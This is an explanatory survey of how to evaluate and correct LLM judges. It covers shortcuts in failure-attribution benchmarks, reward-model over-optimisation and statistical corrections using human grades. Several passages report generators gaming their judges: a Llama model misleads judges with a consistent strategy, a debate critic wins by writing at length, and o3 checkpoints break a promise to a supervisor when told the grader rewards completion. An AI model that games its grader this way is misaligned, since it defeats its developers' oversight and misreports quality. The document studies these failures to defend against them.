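The human labels can remain useful after the judge is outdated, because the shop can use them to test each new prompted model or to tune a newer base model. They become less representative as the chatbot changes, so a test of current accuracy needs some recent replies.

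*Who Drifted* (2026) describes using a fixed set of human-labeled examples to detect changes in a judge. If the judge's scores on those examples move, the judge must have changed. A tuned judge with frozen weights would keep passing this test even as its accuracy on new replies declined.

Norman and colleagues saw a newer general model improve much more on objective correctness than on human preferences, so a tuned judge's lead over general models may last longer where the labels reflect one group's taste or policy. The shelf-life experiments used only questions with an answer key, so it is unknown how quickly the judge itself would age on such labels.

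## Finding the faulty step in an agent's run: near-perfect scores from a shortcut

In the shelf-life experiments, an answer key supplied the labels. For an AI agent, which works through a task in many steps, a similar check can show that a run failed but not where it went wrong. Finding the faulty step, which researchers call failure attribution, requires reading long logs. This is slow, so developers would like a judge to do it.

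ALFAgent is an agent that does household chores in a text game. In one run, it has to find a book. At step 7 it writes that a drawer is empty and that it should keep searching. At step 8 it writes that the book "has been accounted for" and heads for the sofa to put the book down. Step 8 is the error, which a careful judge would confirm by comparing it with step 7.

Labelling such errors by hand takes experts a long time. The original benchmark, Who&When, has only 184 failed runs. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), the best method tested on Who&When named the right step just 14.2% of the time.

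*Who&When Pro* (2026) presents a much larger successor, with 12,326 failed runs that needed no hand labelling. Its developers replayed a successful run exactly up to a chosen step, where they added an instruction to the agent's prompt that caused an error. They then let the agent continue and kept the run only if it failed. The label is the step where they injected the error.

### Where the reasoning stops

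Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that this procedure made the faulty step easy to locate in the ALFAgent runs. ALFAgent normally writes a short piece of reasoning at each step, but the steps after the injected error have none. In 310 of 311 runs, the faulty step is the last one with reasoning, and the remaining run has no reasoning at all. A rule that picks the last step with any reasoning is therefore 99.7% accurate without using what the reasoning says.

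Among the benchmark's eight text-based agent systems, only ALFAgent has this trace. One other system, smolagents, records reasoning at each step, but its reasoning almost always continues to the end of the run.

In both systems, however, the faulty step can also be identified by its wording. Xu and Gao trained a simple classifier that scores each step separately by its words and word pairs. Using only the reasoning text, it found the faulty step in all 311 ALFAgent runs and in 95.2% of 3,276 smolagents runs. In ALFAgent, words such as "already", "so" and "now" were its strongest indicators of a faulty step. Some injected errors begin with a stock phrase such as "Repetitive loop", but deleting these phrases lowered accuracy only to 98.4%.

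The classifier may be detecting mistakes that are obvious from the sentence alone, or a style that comes from the injected instruction. Xu and Gao could not separate the two explanations. Either way, a judge can score almost perfectly on these runs without checking one step against another.

### Adding reasoning after the error

Xu and Gao fine-tuned two open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-8B, with LoRA to see what a judge learns from such labels. They trained each model twice, with different random seeds. They split the ALFAgent runs into five parts, keeping runs of the same task together, and tested each judge on the part left out of its training.

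The researchers then altered the test runs by having DeepSeek V4 Pro write a sentence of reasoning for every empty step after the error, giving a purpose for the agent's action. The reasoning now continued to step 30, the last step, while the error stayed where it was. In a milder version, they added the same generic sentence to each empty step instead. The table gives the percentage of the 311 runs in which each judge named the faulty step.

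| Judge | Original runs | Generic sentence added | Task-related reasoning added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 58.8 | 61.1 | 54.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, prompted | 57.2 | 54.7 | 48.2 |
| o3, prompted | 56.3 | 60.8 | – |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 51.4 | 50.5 | 46.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, tuned, first seed | 100.0 | 70.4 | 2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, tuned, second seed | 99.7 | 40.5 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, tuned, first seed | 99.7 | 86.5 | 64.0 |
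| Qwen3-8B, tuned, second seed | 99.7 | 98.4 | 68.8 |

On the original runs, the tuned judges beat GPT-4.1 by 41 points. Before training, the smaller model scored 5.5%, close to the 3.3% expected from guessing among 30 steps. The tuned judges lost 31 to 99 points when task-related reasoning was added after the error, while the prompted judges tested lost at most 9.

The wording of the added text explains little of the judges' drop in score. The word classifier, which cannot detect where the reasoning stops, lost only 9 points on the same altered runs. Unfamiliar text alone did not cause the drop either, since the two tuned judges the researchers tested lost no points when the generic sentence came before the error instead of after it.

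The tuned judges had not learned the simple rule of picking the last step with reasoning. That rule would have moved their answers to step 30, but at most 26 of 310 answers moved there for any of the four judges. The smaller model's answers mostly moved to step 29. With the generic sentence, every correct answer from the larger model that became wrong moved to the step just after the error, where the original reasoning ended and the added text began. The judges still depended on the end of the original reasoning, so counting only the answers that moved to step 30 would have missed the problem.

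The larger tuned model still scored 64.0% and 68.8% on the altered runs, well above the 46.9% it scored without tuning. It may have learned something useful about errors, or it may have relied instead on their wording, which the alteration left intact. Rewording the faulty step did not lower its accuracy, but this is weak evidence that it wasn't relying on wording, because the word classifier still found 273 of 285 errors after the rewording.

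### Why splitting the data by task did not reveal the problem

Keeping all runs of a task in the same split prevents a judge from scoring well by memorizing the task, but not by using an artifact that the injection procedure leaves in every run. The reasoning stopped at the error in both the training and held-out runs, so the shortcut worked equally well on unseen tasks. Adding more held-out tasks from the same procedure would have made the score look more reliable without exposing the shortcut.

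*ReCast* (2026) relies on the same safeguard. It describes training on 80% of Who&When Pro's 6,257 text runs and testing on the other 20%, with no task in both portions. ALFAgent supplies only 5% of these runs, but smolagents supplies 52%, and in smolagents runs the wording of a single step is usually enough to identify the error.

A test set is more informative when its labels come from a different procedure than the training labels. *Aegis* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) injected errors into multi-agent conversations and tuned judges to name the faulty agents. Tuning raised a 14-billion-parameter model's F1 score for naming agents from 35.8% to 76.5% on held-out conversations with injected errors, but only from 49.9% to 51.1% on the human-labelled failures in Who&When.

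Kong and colleagues also found that in-domain results kept improving with more passes through the training data, while results on Who&When peaked after two passes and then fell. They suggest that the model had begun to learn the style of the synthetic data. Differences in tasks and agent systems may also have limited the transfer. A test on held-out synthetic data alone would have shown only the large gain.

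### Four tests for a benchmark

Xu and Gao propose four tests that developers can run without collecting new labels.

Input restriction checks whether a predictor can find the label from only part of the run, such as the position of each step. On Who&When Pro's video tasks, which come from two agent systems, always naming the final step was right 63.3% of the time on average, compared with 59.8% for GPT-4.1. A predictor like this shows that a shortcut exists, but not that a particular judge uses it.

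Cue following tests whether a judge uses the shortcut. The test moves the cue but leaves the error in place, as with the added reasoning in ALFAgent. None of the 361 correct answers from GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 moved to the new end of the reasoning. The tuned judges' answers rarely moved there either, so Xu and Gao also measure the change in accuracy.

Residual accuracy is the judge's accuracy on the runs that the shortcut gets wrong. On 168 runs from one of the video systems, GPT-4.1 found 27 of the 45 errors that always naming the final step missed, or 60%. That looks like a clear advantage, but it also missed 39 errors that the rule found. The two counts belong together because

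judge's accuracy − rule's accuracy = G − L,

where G is the share of all runs that only the judge gets right and L the share that only the rule gets right. Here the difference is (27 − 39) / 168, so GPT-4.1 was 7.1 points worse than the rule.

The last test, aggregation, rescores the same predictions with another metric or another mix of examples. On 600 Aegis conversations, blaming every agent gave an F1 score of 49.2%, close to GPT-4.1's 50.0%. This version of F1 pools the names from all conversations, so finding many of the faulty agents can make up for accusing innocent ones. When a prediction counted only if it named exactly the right set of agents, GPT-4.1 scored 20.7% and blaming everyone scored 1.5%.

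### AFTraj: injected and natural failures reverse the ranking

Changing the mix of examples matters most on AFTraj, a benchmark that Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) introduced in *AgentForesight*. It combines injected errors with natural failures, which agents produced on their own. The judge reads a run one turn at a time and must raise an alarm and name the faulty turn. Xu and Gao compared prompted judges with two trained classifiers on 163 failures (108 injected and 55 natural). One classifier uses only the words of the current turn. The other, a probe, uses the hidden states of Qwen3-8B after that model has processed the run so far. The table gives the percentage of faulty turns each method found.

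| Method | Injected | Natural | All 163 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current-turn word classifier | 65.7 | 20.0 | 50.3 |
| Probe | 77.8 | 30.9 | 62.0 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 48.1 | 54.5 | 50.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, prompted | 63.9 | 54.5 | 60.7 |

The word classifier and GPT-4.1 tie overall, but only because the classifier's lead on injected failures cancels its deficit on natural ones. The probe and DeepSeek also change places. If injected failures make up a share w of the test, the probe's lead in percentage points is

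13.9w − 23.6(1 − w).

The probe and DeepSeek tie when w is about 63%. In the released test w is 66.3%, so the probe scores slightly higher, but with equal weights DeepSeek would lead by 4.9 points. A developer whose agents fail naturally would care most about the second column, where both prompted judges do far better than the trained classifiers.

The type of task may explain part of the reversal, because every coding failure was injected and most failures on web and research tasks were natural. On web and research tasks alone, the classifiers' advantage on injected failures was much smaller and could have been chance. In a separate experiment on 468 failures from these tasks, a classifier that used a turn's words found 64.2% of injected errors, while one that used mainly the turn's position, length and speaker found 44.6%. On natural failures, using the words gave no advantage: the first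 classifier found 58.1% of errors and the second 63.1%. Injected errors therefore seem to have recognisable wording even within one type of task.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 labeled the faulty turn in the natural failures, using five calls to propose candidates and three to check each one. Prompted judges may do well on these failures partly because they tend to agree with another language model.

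The same researchers tuned a 7-billion-parameter judge, AgentForesight-7B, on AFTraj. It beat DeepSeek V4 Pro by 29.6 points in coding, where all the failures were injected, but by 6.9 points on web and research tasks. A shortcut in the injected errors would produce this pattern, although Xu and Gao did not audit this judge.

AgentForesight-7B also scored 57.7% on the human-labelled Who&When runs, compared with 38.1% for GPT-4.1. This is weaker evidence that its skill transfers than it appears, because the two percentages cannot come from the same number of runs. Each judge's score probably counts only the runs in which it raised an alarm, so AgentForesight-7B may have been scored on fewer and easier runs.

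### How far to trust the prompted judges

The prompted judges on ALFAgent were robust to the added reasoning, but they were wrong in about four of every ten original runs. When GPT-4.1 was wrong, it usually picked a step later than the real error, perhaps because the consequences were easier to see than the cause. It was right in only 8 of the 53 runs where the faulty step explicitly mentioned repetition. Xu and Gao moved the cue only in ALFAgent, so prompted judges may still follow other shortcuts.

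The uncertainty remains with newer models. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), the three main judges, from different model families, all named the same step in only 3 of 57 runs. The judges based on GPT-6 reported a mistake in nearly every failed run, but also in 8 of 10 successful runs.

Some of this disagreement may come from the labels, because a run can contain several mistakes that a developer would want to fix. Xu and Gao counted only the benchmark's answer as correct, so they marked a judge wrong if it named a different but reasonable step.

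### Shortcuts without injected errors

The trace in ALFAgent came from synthetic labels, and its near-perfect accuracy is unusual. Naagarajan and Streif (2026) show in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* that natural failures can produce shortcuts too. They studied customer-service agents that often failed by giving up and transferring the customer to a person. Such a run may have no single step that made success impossible, so by convention the faulty step is the point where the agent gave up. On three sets of runs, always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time.

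The researchers replayed 596 failures and found a step that put the goal out of reach in only 66. On those 66, the rule of always naming the last step did little better than chance. Part of the prompted judges' apparent weakness also came from the convention that giving up counts as the decisive step. Once the prompt explained this, one judge's accuracy on a set of airline runs rose to 85%, though the last-step rule still scored 88%.

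Naagarajan and Streif recommend reporting a judge's lead over the best rule that uses only position:

lift = judge's accuracy − best position rule's accuracy.

On one part of the human-labelled Who&When benchmark, always naming the first step is right 15.9% of the time, while the best published method reaches 51.6%, so position alone cannot explain that method's success. A method that beats this baseline may still rely on other shortcuts, such as the wording of injected errors or the polish of an answer, which the open judges of 2023 favoured. Before tuning a judge on synthetic failures, a developer can check how well simple rules, such as always naming the first step, predict the labels. After tuning, the developer can test the judge on natural failures with new human verdicts.

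## Using a tuned judge as a training signal

Developers also use judges to train generators, with the judge's score as the reward. A blind spot in the judge does more harm here than on a fixed test, because training pushes the generator towards outputs the judge overrates.

Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the shop chatbot's replies is bad in a particular way, and the judge always gives such replies the top score. This flaw lowers the judge's accuracy on a held-out test by only about 0.1 percentage points, which nobody would notice. If the chatbot writes ten candidates for each customer and the shop sends the one with the highest score, about 1% of the replies sent will be of this kind. With 1,000 candidates, the share is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. Translation systems that choose candidates by a metric's score run the same risk. Reinforcement learning can also amplify the flaw, because it makes high-scoring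 outputs more probable at every step, so a rare output can become the usual one.

### The true score rises, then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then trained a generator to raise its score from one of the smaller models and tracked its score from the large model, which they treated as the true score.

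For reinforcement learning, the true score followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

R is the gain in true score over the original generator, and d measures how far training has moved the generator. d is the square root of the KL divergence, which is the average of log(p_new / p_old) over the trained generator's outputs, where p_new and p_old are the probabilities that the trained and original generators give to an output. The constant α sets how fast the true score rises at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. Both depend on the reward model. The table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.5.

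| Distance d | KL divergence | Gain in true score R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.31 |
| 2.7 | 7.4 | 1.36 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.23 |
| 6 | 36 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 64 | −0.32 |

The peak comes at d = e^(α/β − 1), here about 2.7. Beyond d = 7.4, the generator is worse than it was before training. The score from the smaller reward model keeps rising, so a developer who saw only that score would have no reason to stop training.

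Gao and colleagues distinguish two main causes. The first is random error in the judge's score, because selecting high-scoring outputs also selects those the judge overrated by chance. If true quality and error have equal variance, only half of each gain in score reflects better quality, but this effect alone never lowers true quality. They attribute the fall in true quality mostly to the second cause, outputs unlike those the judge was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the judge may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

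*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve also fits methods that learn directly from preferences without a separate reward model. But the generators in the 2022 paper were too weak to manipulate a judge, and the paper warns that the curve might break down for models that could.

### Similar agreement, different results

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the design with newer models in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. The reference judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, scored each answer from 0 to 9. The researchers tuned Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters as judges on about 164,000 of these scored answers. Some judges output only a score. Others reasoned first; they learned to copy gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning and then went through a round of reinforcement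 learning.

Tuning greatly raised agreement with the reference on a fixed test of 738 examples. For the 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning, Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.417 to 0.878. The tuned reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters reached 0.859 and 0.893, so these results gave little reason to prefer either type.

The researchers then used the judges to train three generators of 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps, and gpt-oss-120b gave reference scores to the generators' responses to 1,000 held-out requests. With the non-reasoning judges, most generators eventually got the top score from the judge that trained them, while their reference scores rose and then collapsed. Larger judges delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. With the two reasoning judges, the reference scores kept rising, slowly at first and quickly after 700 to 1,000 steps.

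In one variant, Liu and colleagues gave the judge without reasoning a rubric that gpt-oss-120b wrote for each request. In another, they trained the reasoning judge by reinforcement learning alone, without having it copy the reference judge's reasoning.

| Tuned judge | Agreement with the reference on the fixed test | Judges that gave the trained generators high scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.878 | Training judge only |
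| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 0.897 | Training judge only |
| 8B, reasoning, not copied | 0.860 | Training judge only |
| 4B, reasoning, copied | 0.859 | Training judge and reference |
| 8B, reasoning, copied | 0.893 | Training judge and reference |

The judge with the highest agreement was among the failures, and two judges with almost identical agreement, 0.860 and 0.859, led to opposite results. Agreement on a fixed test of this kind is a poor predictor of how well a judge will work as a reward.

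### The outputs misled the reference judge too

The reference scores suggested that the reasoning judges had solved the problem, and a public benchmark seemed to confirm it. In the creative writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, GPT-4.1 compares each model's answers with those of Gemini 2.0 Flash. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge had a win rate of 89.6%, between Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and o3 (92.4%).

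The researchers then read 100 of the outputs and found that the model consistently used a strategy that misled judges into giving high marks. The judges already had instructions to look for outputs crafted to win a high score and to mark these very low. Adding rules aimed at this strategy did not help gpt-oss-120b detect it.

A second Llama model, trained against a reasoning judge that compared pairs of responses, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the benchmark's hard technical prompts, also by misleading the judge. The first model scored 39.1% on the hard prompts, and generators built from two Qwen models did not reach the same level on the benchmark, so training does not always lead to this result, even with the same judge.

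This failure is more serious than the one in 2022, when a drop in the reference score revealed the problem. gpt-oss-120b supplied the judge's training labels and also graded the finished generator, so anything it wrongly rated highly counted as quality at both stages. The JudgeLM test was circular in the same way, since GPT-4 supplied both the training and test labels, but no generator was being optimised against the judge.

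Copying the reference judge's reasoning probably passed on its weaknesses as well as its skill. Generators trained against judges that had not copied the reasoning learned tricks that worked only on the training judge, and training against an untuned Qwen3-4B judge improved the reference score only a little. If this explanation is right, a tuned judge that closely imitates its reference can make over-optimisation harder to detect.

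### Judges that share a blind spot

gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 both come from OpenAI, which may matter because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. Arena-Hard-V2's other default judge is Gemini 2.5, but Liu and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 because its versions are easier to track. So their results do not show whether a judge from another developer would have caught the problem.

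Using several developers' models at once helps less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families label the logical relation between sentences, and compared their answers with the majority of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel of k judges is worth is roughly

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, n is 2.18. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and its best single member 71.8%, while nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9% of items.

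Those judges evaluated ordinary text, not text from a generator trained against them. Such training makes matters worse, because the generator can learn to exploit errors that all the judges share. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that averaging several reward models reduced some forms of over-optimisation but not others, because all the models had similar error patterns. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a generator trained against a group of evaluators improved at first, but later its reward kept rising while its accuracy on school mathematics fell, as had happened with a single evaluator.

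Disagreement among judges is an unreliable warning sign for the same reason. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that disagreement reveals errors specific to one judge but not errors that all the judges share.

### Better judges

Mathematics problems have an answer key, so researchers can check solutions without relying on a language model. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small generators on school mathematics using prompted judges that saw each solution but not the correct answer. The table shows results for a 1.5-billion-parameter generator on 200 held-out problems before and after 150 training steps.

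| Source of the reward | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B judge | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |
| Qwen2.5 3B judge | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% |
| Qwen2.5 7B judge | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |
| Answer key | – | 61% → 65% |

Training against the largest judge did the least damage, but it brought no lasting gain in accuracy either. This judge accepted 22% of wrong answers before training and 54% of those written late in training. Training with the answer key did improve this generator's accuracy, by 5.4 points in a larger test on 500 problems. An even smaller generator showed no clear gain with the answer key, so its flat accuracy cannot be attributed to the judges.

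Another approach is to help the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics with the weaker Flash Lite as a fixed judge. When the judge read only the solution, the reward it gave rose while the model's accuracy and the reliability of the verdicts fell. In the debate version, the model being trained also acted as a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution.

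Debate kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% with an answer key as the reward. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters more than the two-point gain because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training.

In early trials the critic itself exploited the judge, winning almost every debate by writing at length, until the researchers limited its critiques to 150 words. Kenton and colleagues think players will probably exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They also expect persuasive but unsound arguments to be harder to detect in subjective tasks, where developers most often need a judge. A simpler change, showing the judge two solutions side by side, made the problem appear sooner.

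### Retraining on new outputs

If a judge fails because the outputs have changed, new labels on current outputs should help. The 2022 formula gives an optimistic estimate of how much. Dividing a distance d into k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds β d log k to the true score. With the invented values above, covering a distance of 4 in one round gains 1.23, while four rounds of distance 1 gain 1.00 each, or 4.00 in total. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same and that the distances add up.

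*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that over-optimisation tended to shrink with each round of training, but so did the gains. Starting each round from the original generator was reliable but restrictive. With other starting points, the generator often did not recover from damage done in an early round.

A judge that is updated on new outputs also needs an outside standard. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) describes a system that rewrites its grading criteria as the generator improves. The system rewards criteria that separate the current outputs, but criteria that reversed every verdict would separate them equally well, so it also checks the criteria against answers with a known ranking. Generators trained with evaluators updated this way did better than those trained with outdated evaluators.

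Fresh outputs can mislead a developer about which judge needs retraining. Suppose a good shop reply must both follow the policy and answer the question, and one judge checks only the policy. As the chatbot learns the policy, nearly all its remaining failures are replies that follow the policy but miss the question. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, calculate what happens to the judge's AUC, the chance that it scores a random good reply above a random bad one, with ties counting half. For a perfect policy judge,

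AUC = 1 − q/2,

where q is the share of bad replies that follow the policy. In a mathematics experiment where one judge checked the answer format, training raised the equivalent share from 0.16 to 0.96. A perfect format judge would have dropped from 0.92 to 0.52, close to chance, without making a single new mistake.

Retraining the judge on fresh outputs gives it almost no examples of the failure it is supposed to catch. In a study with ECG data, Cieślak and Łubiński found that this retraining made the judge worse at its task and let more violations through. Keeping old failures in the training data prevented this.

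### Limiting how far training goes

Developers can limit over-optimisation by stopping training early or by adding a penalty that grows with the KL divergence. The penalty worked much like early stopping in the 2022 experiments, where the true score at any given KL divergence was the same with or without it. Liu and colleagues tried four penalty strengths with their 14-billion-parameter judge, and the generator over-optimised under all of them.

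Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the safe distance depends on the amount of training data. In their theory, the largest possible gain in true quality is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of labelled comparisons behind the reward model and K is the permitted KL divergence. Raising K beyond about log M brings no further benefit and risks over-optimisation. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises log M only from 9.2 to 11.5, and the possible gain by about 12%. The formula fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons closely.

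The result suggests that collecting more labels only slowly increases how much optimisation is safe. But those experiments used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to define "true" quality, so the formula does not account for outputs that mislead that model.

### Models that learn to please their grader

Some evidence now supports the 2022 warning about manipulation. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reinforcement learning makes a model more responsive to what its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, rewards. The researchers took checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training, and fine-tuned two copies of each. One copy was trained on documents stating that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other on documents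 stating the reverse.

Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time when they said it rewarded honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The trend varied across other tasks. The results also come from unfinished models, so they do not show how the released o3 behaves.

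A generator with this tendency follows the developer's intentions only where the judge's standard matches them. Højmark and colleagues had to change what the model believed about its grader to see this tendency, so ordinary tests may not reveal it. Replacing a flawed judge with a better one would leave the tendency in place.

### Periodic human grading

People can grade a sample of outputs at intervals during training to estimate true quality without relying on any judge. In Wang's runs with the Qwen2.5 1.5B judge, acceptance rose to 99% while accuracy fell by 18 points. A few hundred human grades at each check would have revealed the drop. An extra check is useful when a judge's scores jump suddenly, as they did after step 700 in the experiment by Liu and colleagues.

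The graders should read whole outputs and be free to report anything strange, since a form with room only for a score might hide the pattern. A small sample would have been enough for the Llama model because its strategy appeared so consistently, but subtler failures need larger samples and more careful graders. People can also be misled, and Kenton and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on human feedback encouraged convincing but factually wrong answers. Graders who check claims against a source, such as the shop's written policy, are less likely to be misled this way than graders who judge by impression.

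## Checking an evaluator against people

Human grades can also show how far to trust a judge's scores and how to correct them. For the comparison to be independent, the judge must not have been built using those grades or have influenced them.

### What makes a human check independent

A developer must check a judge against human verdicts that were not used to train or choose it. Reusing verdicts from the choosing stage is the easier mistake to make. Suppose a developer tests 20 judges on the same 200 replies, and each judge's true rate of agreement with people is 80%. Chance typically moves each result by about 2.8 points. If the judges' errors are independent, the highest score will be about five points too high on average. Judges often share errors, which reduces the inflation but does not remove it. Choosing among prompts has the same effect.

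The human-graded replies should be a random sample of the outputs the judge is grading now, because last year's replies only show how the judge performed on last year's chatbot.

Graders should also work without seeing the judge's verdict, because a confident score or a persuasive explanation can sway them. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), a study of teams of language-model agents, four experts regraded a sample of runs without knowing which model had produced each run, how well it had scored or what the judge had decided. Blind graders can still have guidance, and these experts shared a guideline with worked examples.

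Finally, several people should grade the same replies, so that the developer can compare how the judge disagrees with people to how people disagree with one another. In *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026), two annotators checked a judge's labels on 741 facts from meeting summaries. When the annotators agreed with each other but not with the judge, the judge was too lenient on 84 facts and too strict on 9. An agreement rate alone would not show that most of these errors were lenient.

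On one quality in *The Collaboration Tax*, the judge's agreement with the majority vote was 0.707, while the experts' agreement with one another was 0.398. These figures do not show that the judge was better than an expert, because a majority of four people is steadier than any one of them.

### Why a random split is not enough

Developers often test a tuned judge on a random portion of the labels they collected for training. This shows whether the judge learned to reproduce the labels. But the test replies come from the same generators as the training replies, the same people labeled both, and developers may already have used the test results to choose settings.

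Suppose the shop's graders all believe that the fourteen-day return period starts on delivery, while the policy counts from purchase. The judge learns this mistake from the training labels and is scored as correct when it repeats the mistake on the held-out examples, because the same graders labeled those too. Only new graders who check the policy would expose the error.

Testing an evaluator on a held-out part of its training data can also hide a shortcut, as in the ALFAgent runs, or a loss of accuracy on unseen questions, as in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*.

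### Correcting the judge's average

With an independent sample, the shop can correct the judge's pass rate as well as measure agreement. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) sets out the general method, which combines a few human grades with many automatic ones:

estimate = average judge verdict on all outputs + average of (human verdict − judge verdict) on the human-graded sample.

A pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0. The second term estimates the judge's average error and removes it.

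Suppose the judge passes 80% of 10,000 replies, and people grade a random 200 of them.

| | People pass | People fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 142 | 20 | 162 |
| Judge fails | 6 | 32 | 38 |
| Total | 148 | 52 | 200 |

The judge passed 14 more of these replies than people did, so the estimate is

0.80 + (148 − 162) / 200 = 0.80 − 0.07 = 0.73.

The margin of error has two sources. The judge's verdicts have a variance of 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16, spread over 10,000 replies. The difference between the human and judge verdicts is −1 for 20 replies, +1 for 6 and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 26/200 − 0.07² = 0.125, spread over only 200 replies. The 95% margin is

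1.96 × √(0.16/10,000 + 0.125/200) = 0.050,

or 5 points. The 200 human grades alone would give an estimate of 74% with a margin of 1.96 × √(0.74 × 0.26/200) = 0.061, or about 6 points. Matching the smaller margin without the judge would take about 300 human grades.

The uncorrected 80% is probably about seven points too high, although its margin is only 0.8 points if the shop counts sampling error alone. The corrected figure has a much wider margin. Having the judge grade a million more replies would hardly narrow it, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 human grades.

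*PPI++* (2023) refines this method by multiplying the judge's verdicts by a weight λ in both parts of the formula. A weight of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 gives the estimate above. The best weight here is about 0.70, which moves the estimate to 73.3% and makes it as precise as one from about 335 grades without the judge, instead of the 200 used.

With the best weight, the combined estimate is never less precise than human grades alone, even if the judge is badly biased. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, use this estimate to compare translation systems and show that the share of human grades a judge saves is roughly the square of its correlation with people, measured on the difference between two systems' scores for the same text. The same rule works for a single pass rate. In the shop's sample the correlation is 0.64, so the judge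 saves about 41%, and 120 human grades with the judge give about as precise an estimate as 200 without it. The shop has to estimate the weight from the same sample, so the guarantee about precision is approximate.

The correction fails if the human-graded replies are not a random sample, as *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) notes. Suppose staff review only the replies that the judge marked as failing, perhaps because customers complain about wrongly blocked answers. They would find that about 16% of those replies are good (6 of 38 in the table) and would never see a false pass. The formula would then add 16 points to the judge's 80%, giving 96%.

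The shop can still have people grade a larger share of some kinds of reply if it corrects for the imbalance. It could take separate random samples of passed and failed replies, then weight each group's result by that group's share of all replies. With the rates in the table, this gives 0.80 × 142/162 + 0.20 × 6/38 = 0.733. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) works out how to plan such studies and recommends collecting more human grades where the judge predicts people's ratings poorly.

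### Using an old correction on a new generator

Suppose the shop switches to a new chatbot, and the judge passes 84% of its replies. Subtracting the same seven points as before gives 77%, which looks like a four-point improvement over the old chatbot.

But the new chatbot writes more smoothly, and the judge misses more of its mistakes. On a fresh random sample of 200 replies, the judge passes 168 and people pass 142, with 30 false passes and 4 false fails. The correction is now −13 points, and the estimate is 71%, with a margin of 5.5 points. The new chatbot is probably no better than the old one. The old correction's margin would not have revealed this problem, because it accounts for random variation in the old sample but not for a change in the judge's errors.

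As with the TruthfulQA judge, the average error depends on the share of replies that are good, even if the error rates stay the same. In the first sample, the judge failed 4% of the good replies and passed 38% of the bad ones. At those rates, its average error would be close to zero for a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, so subtracting seven points would be wrong.

The Rogan–Gladen correction, which comes from medical testing, avoids this particular problem:

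true pass rate = (judge's pass rate − b) / (1 − a − b),

where a is the share of good outputs that the judge fails and b the share of bad outputs that it passes. But it still assumes that a and b carry over to the new generator. For the chatbot with smoother replies, b rose from 38% to 52%, and the formula with the old rates gives 79%, even further from the fresh estimate of 71%.

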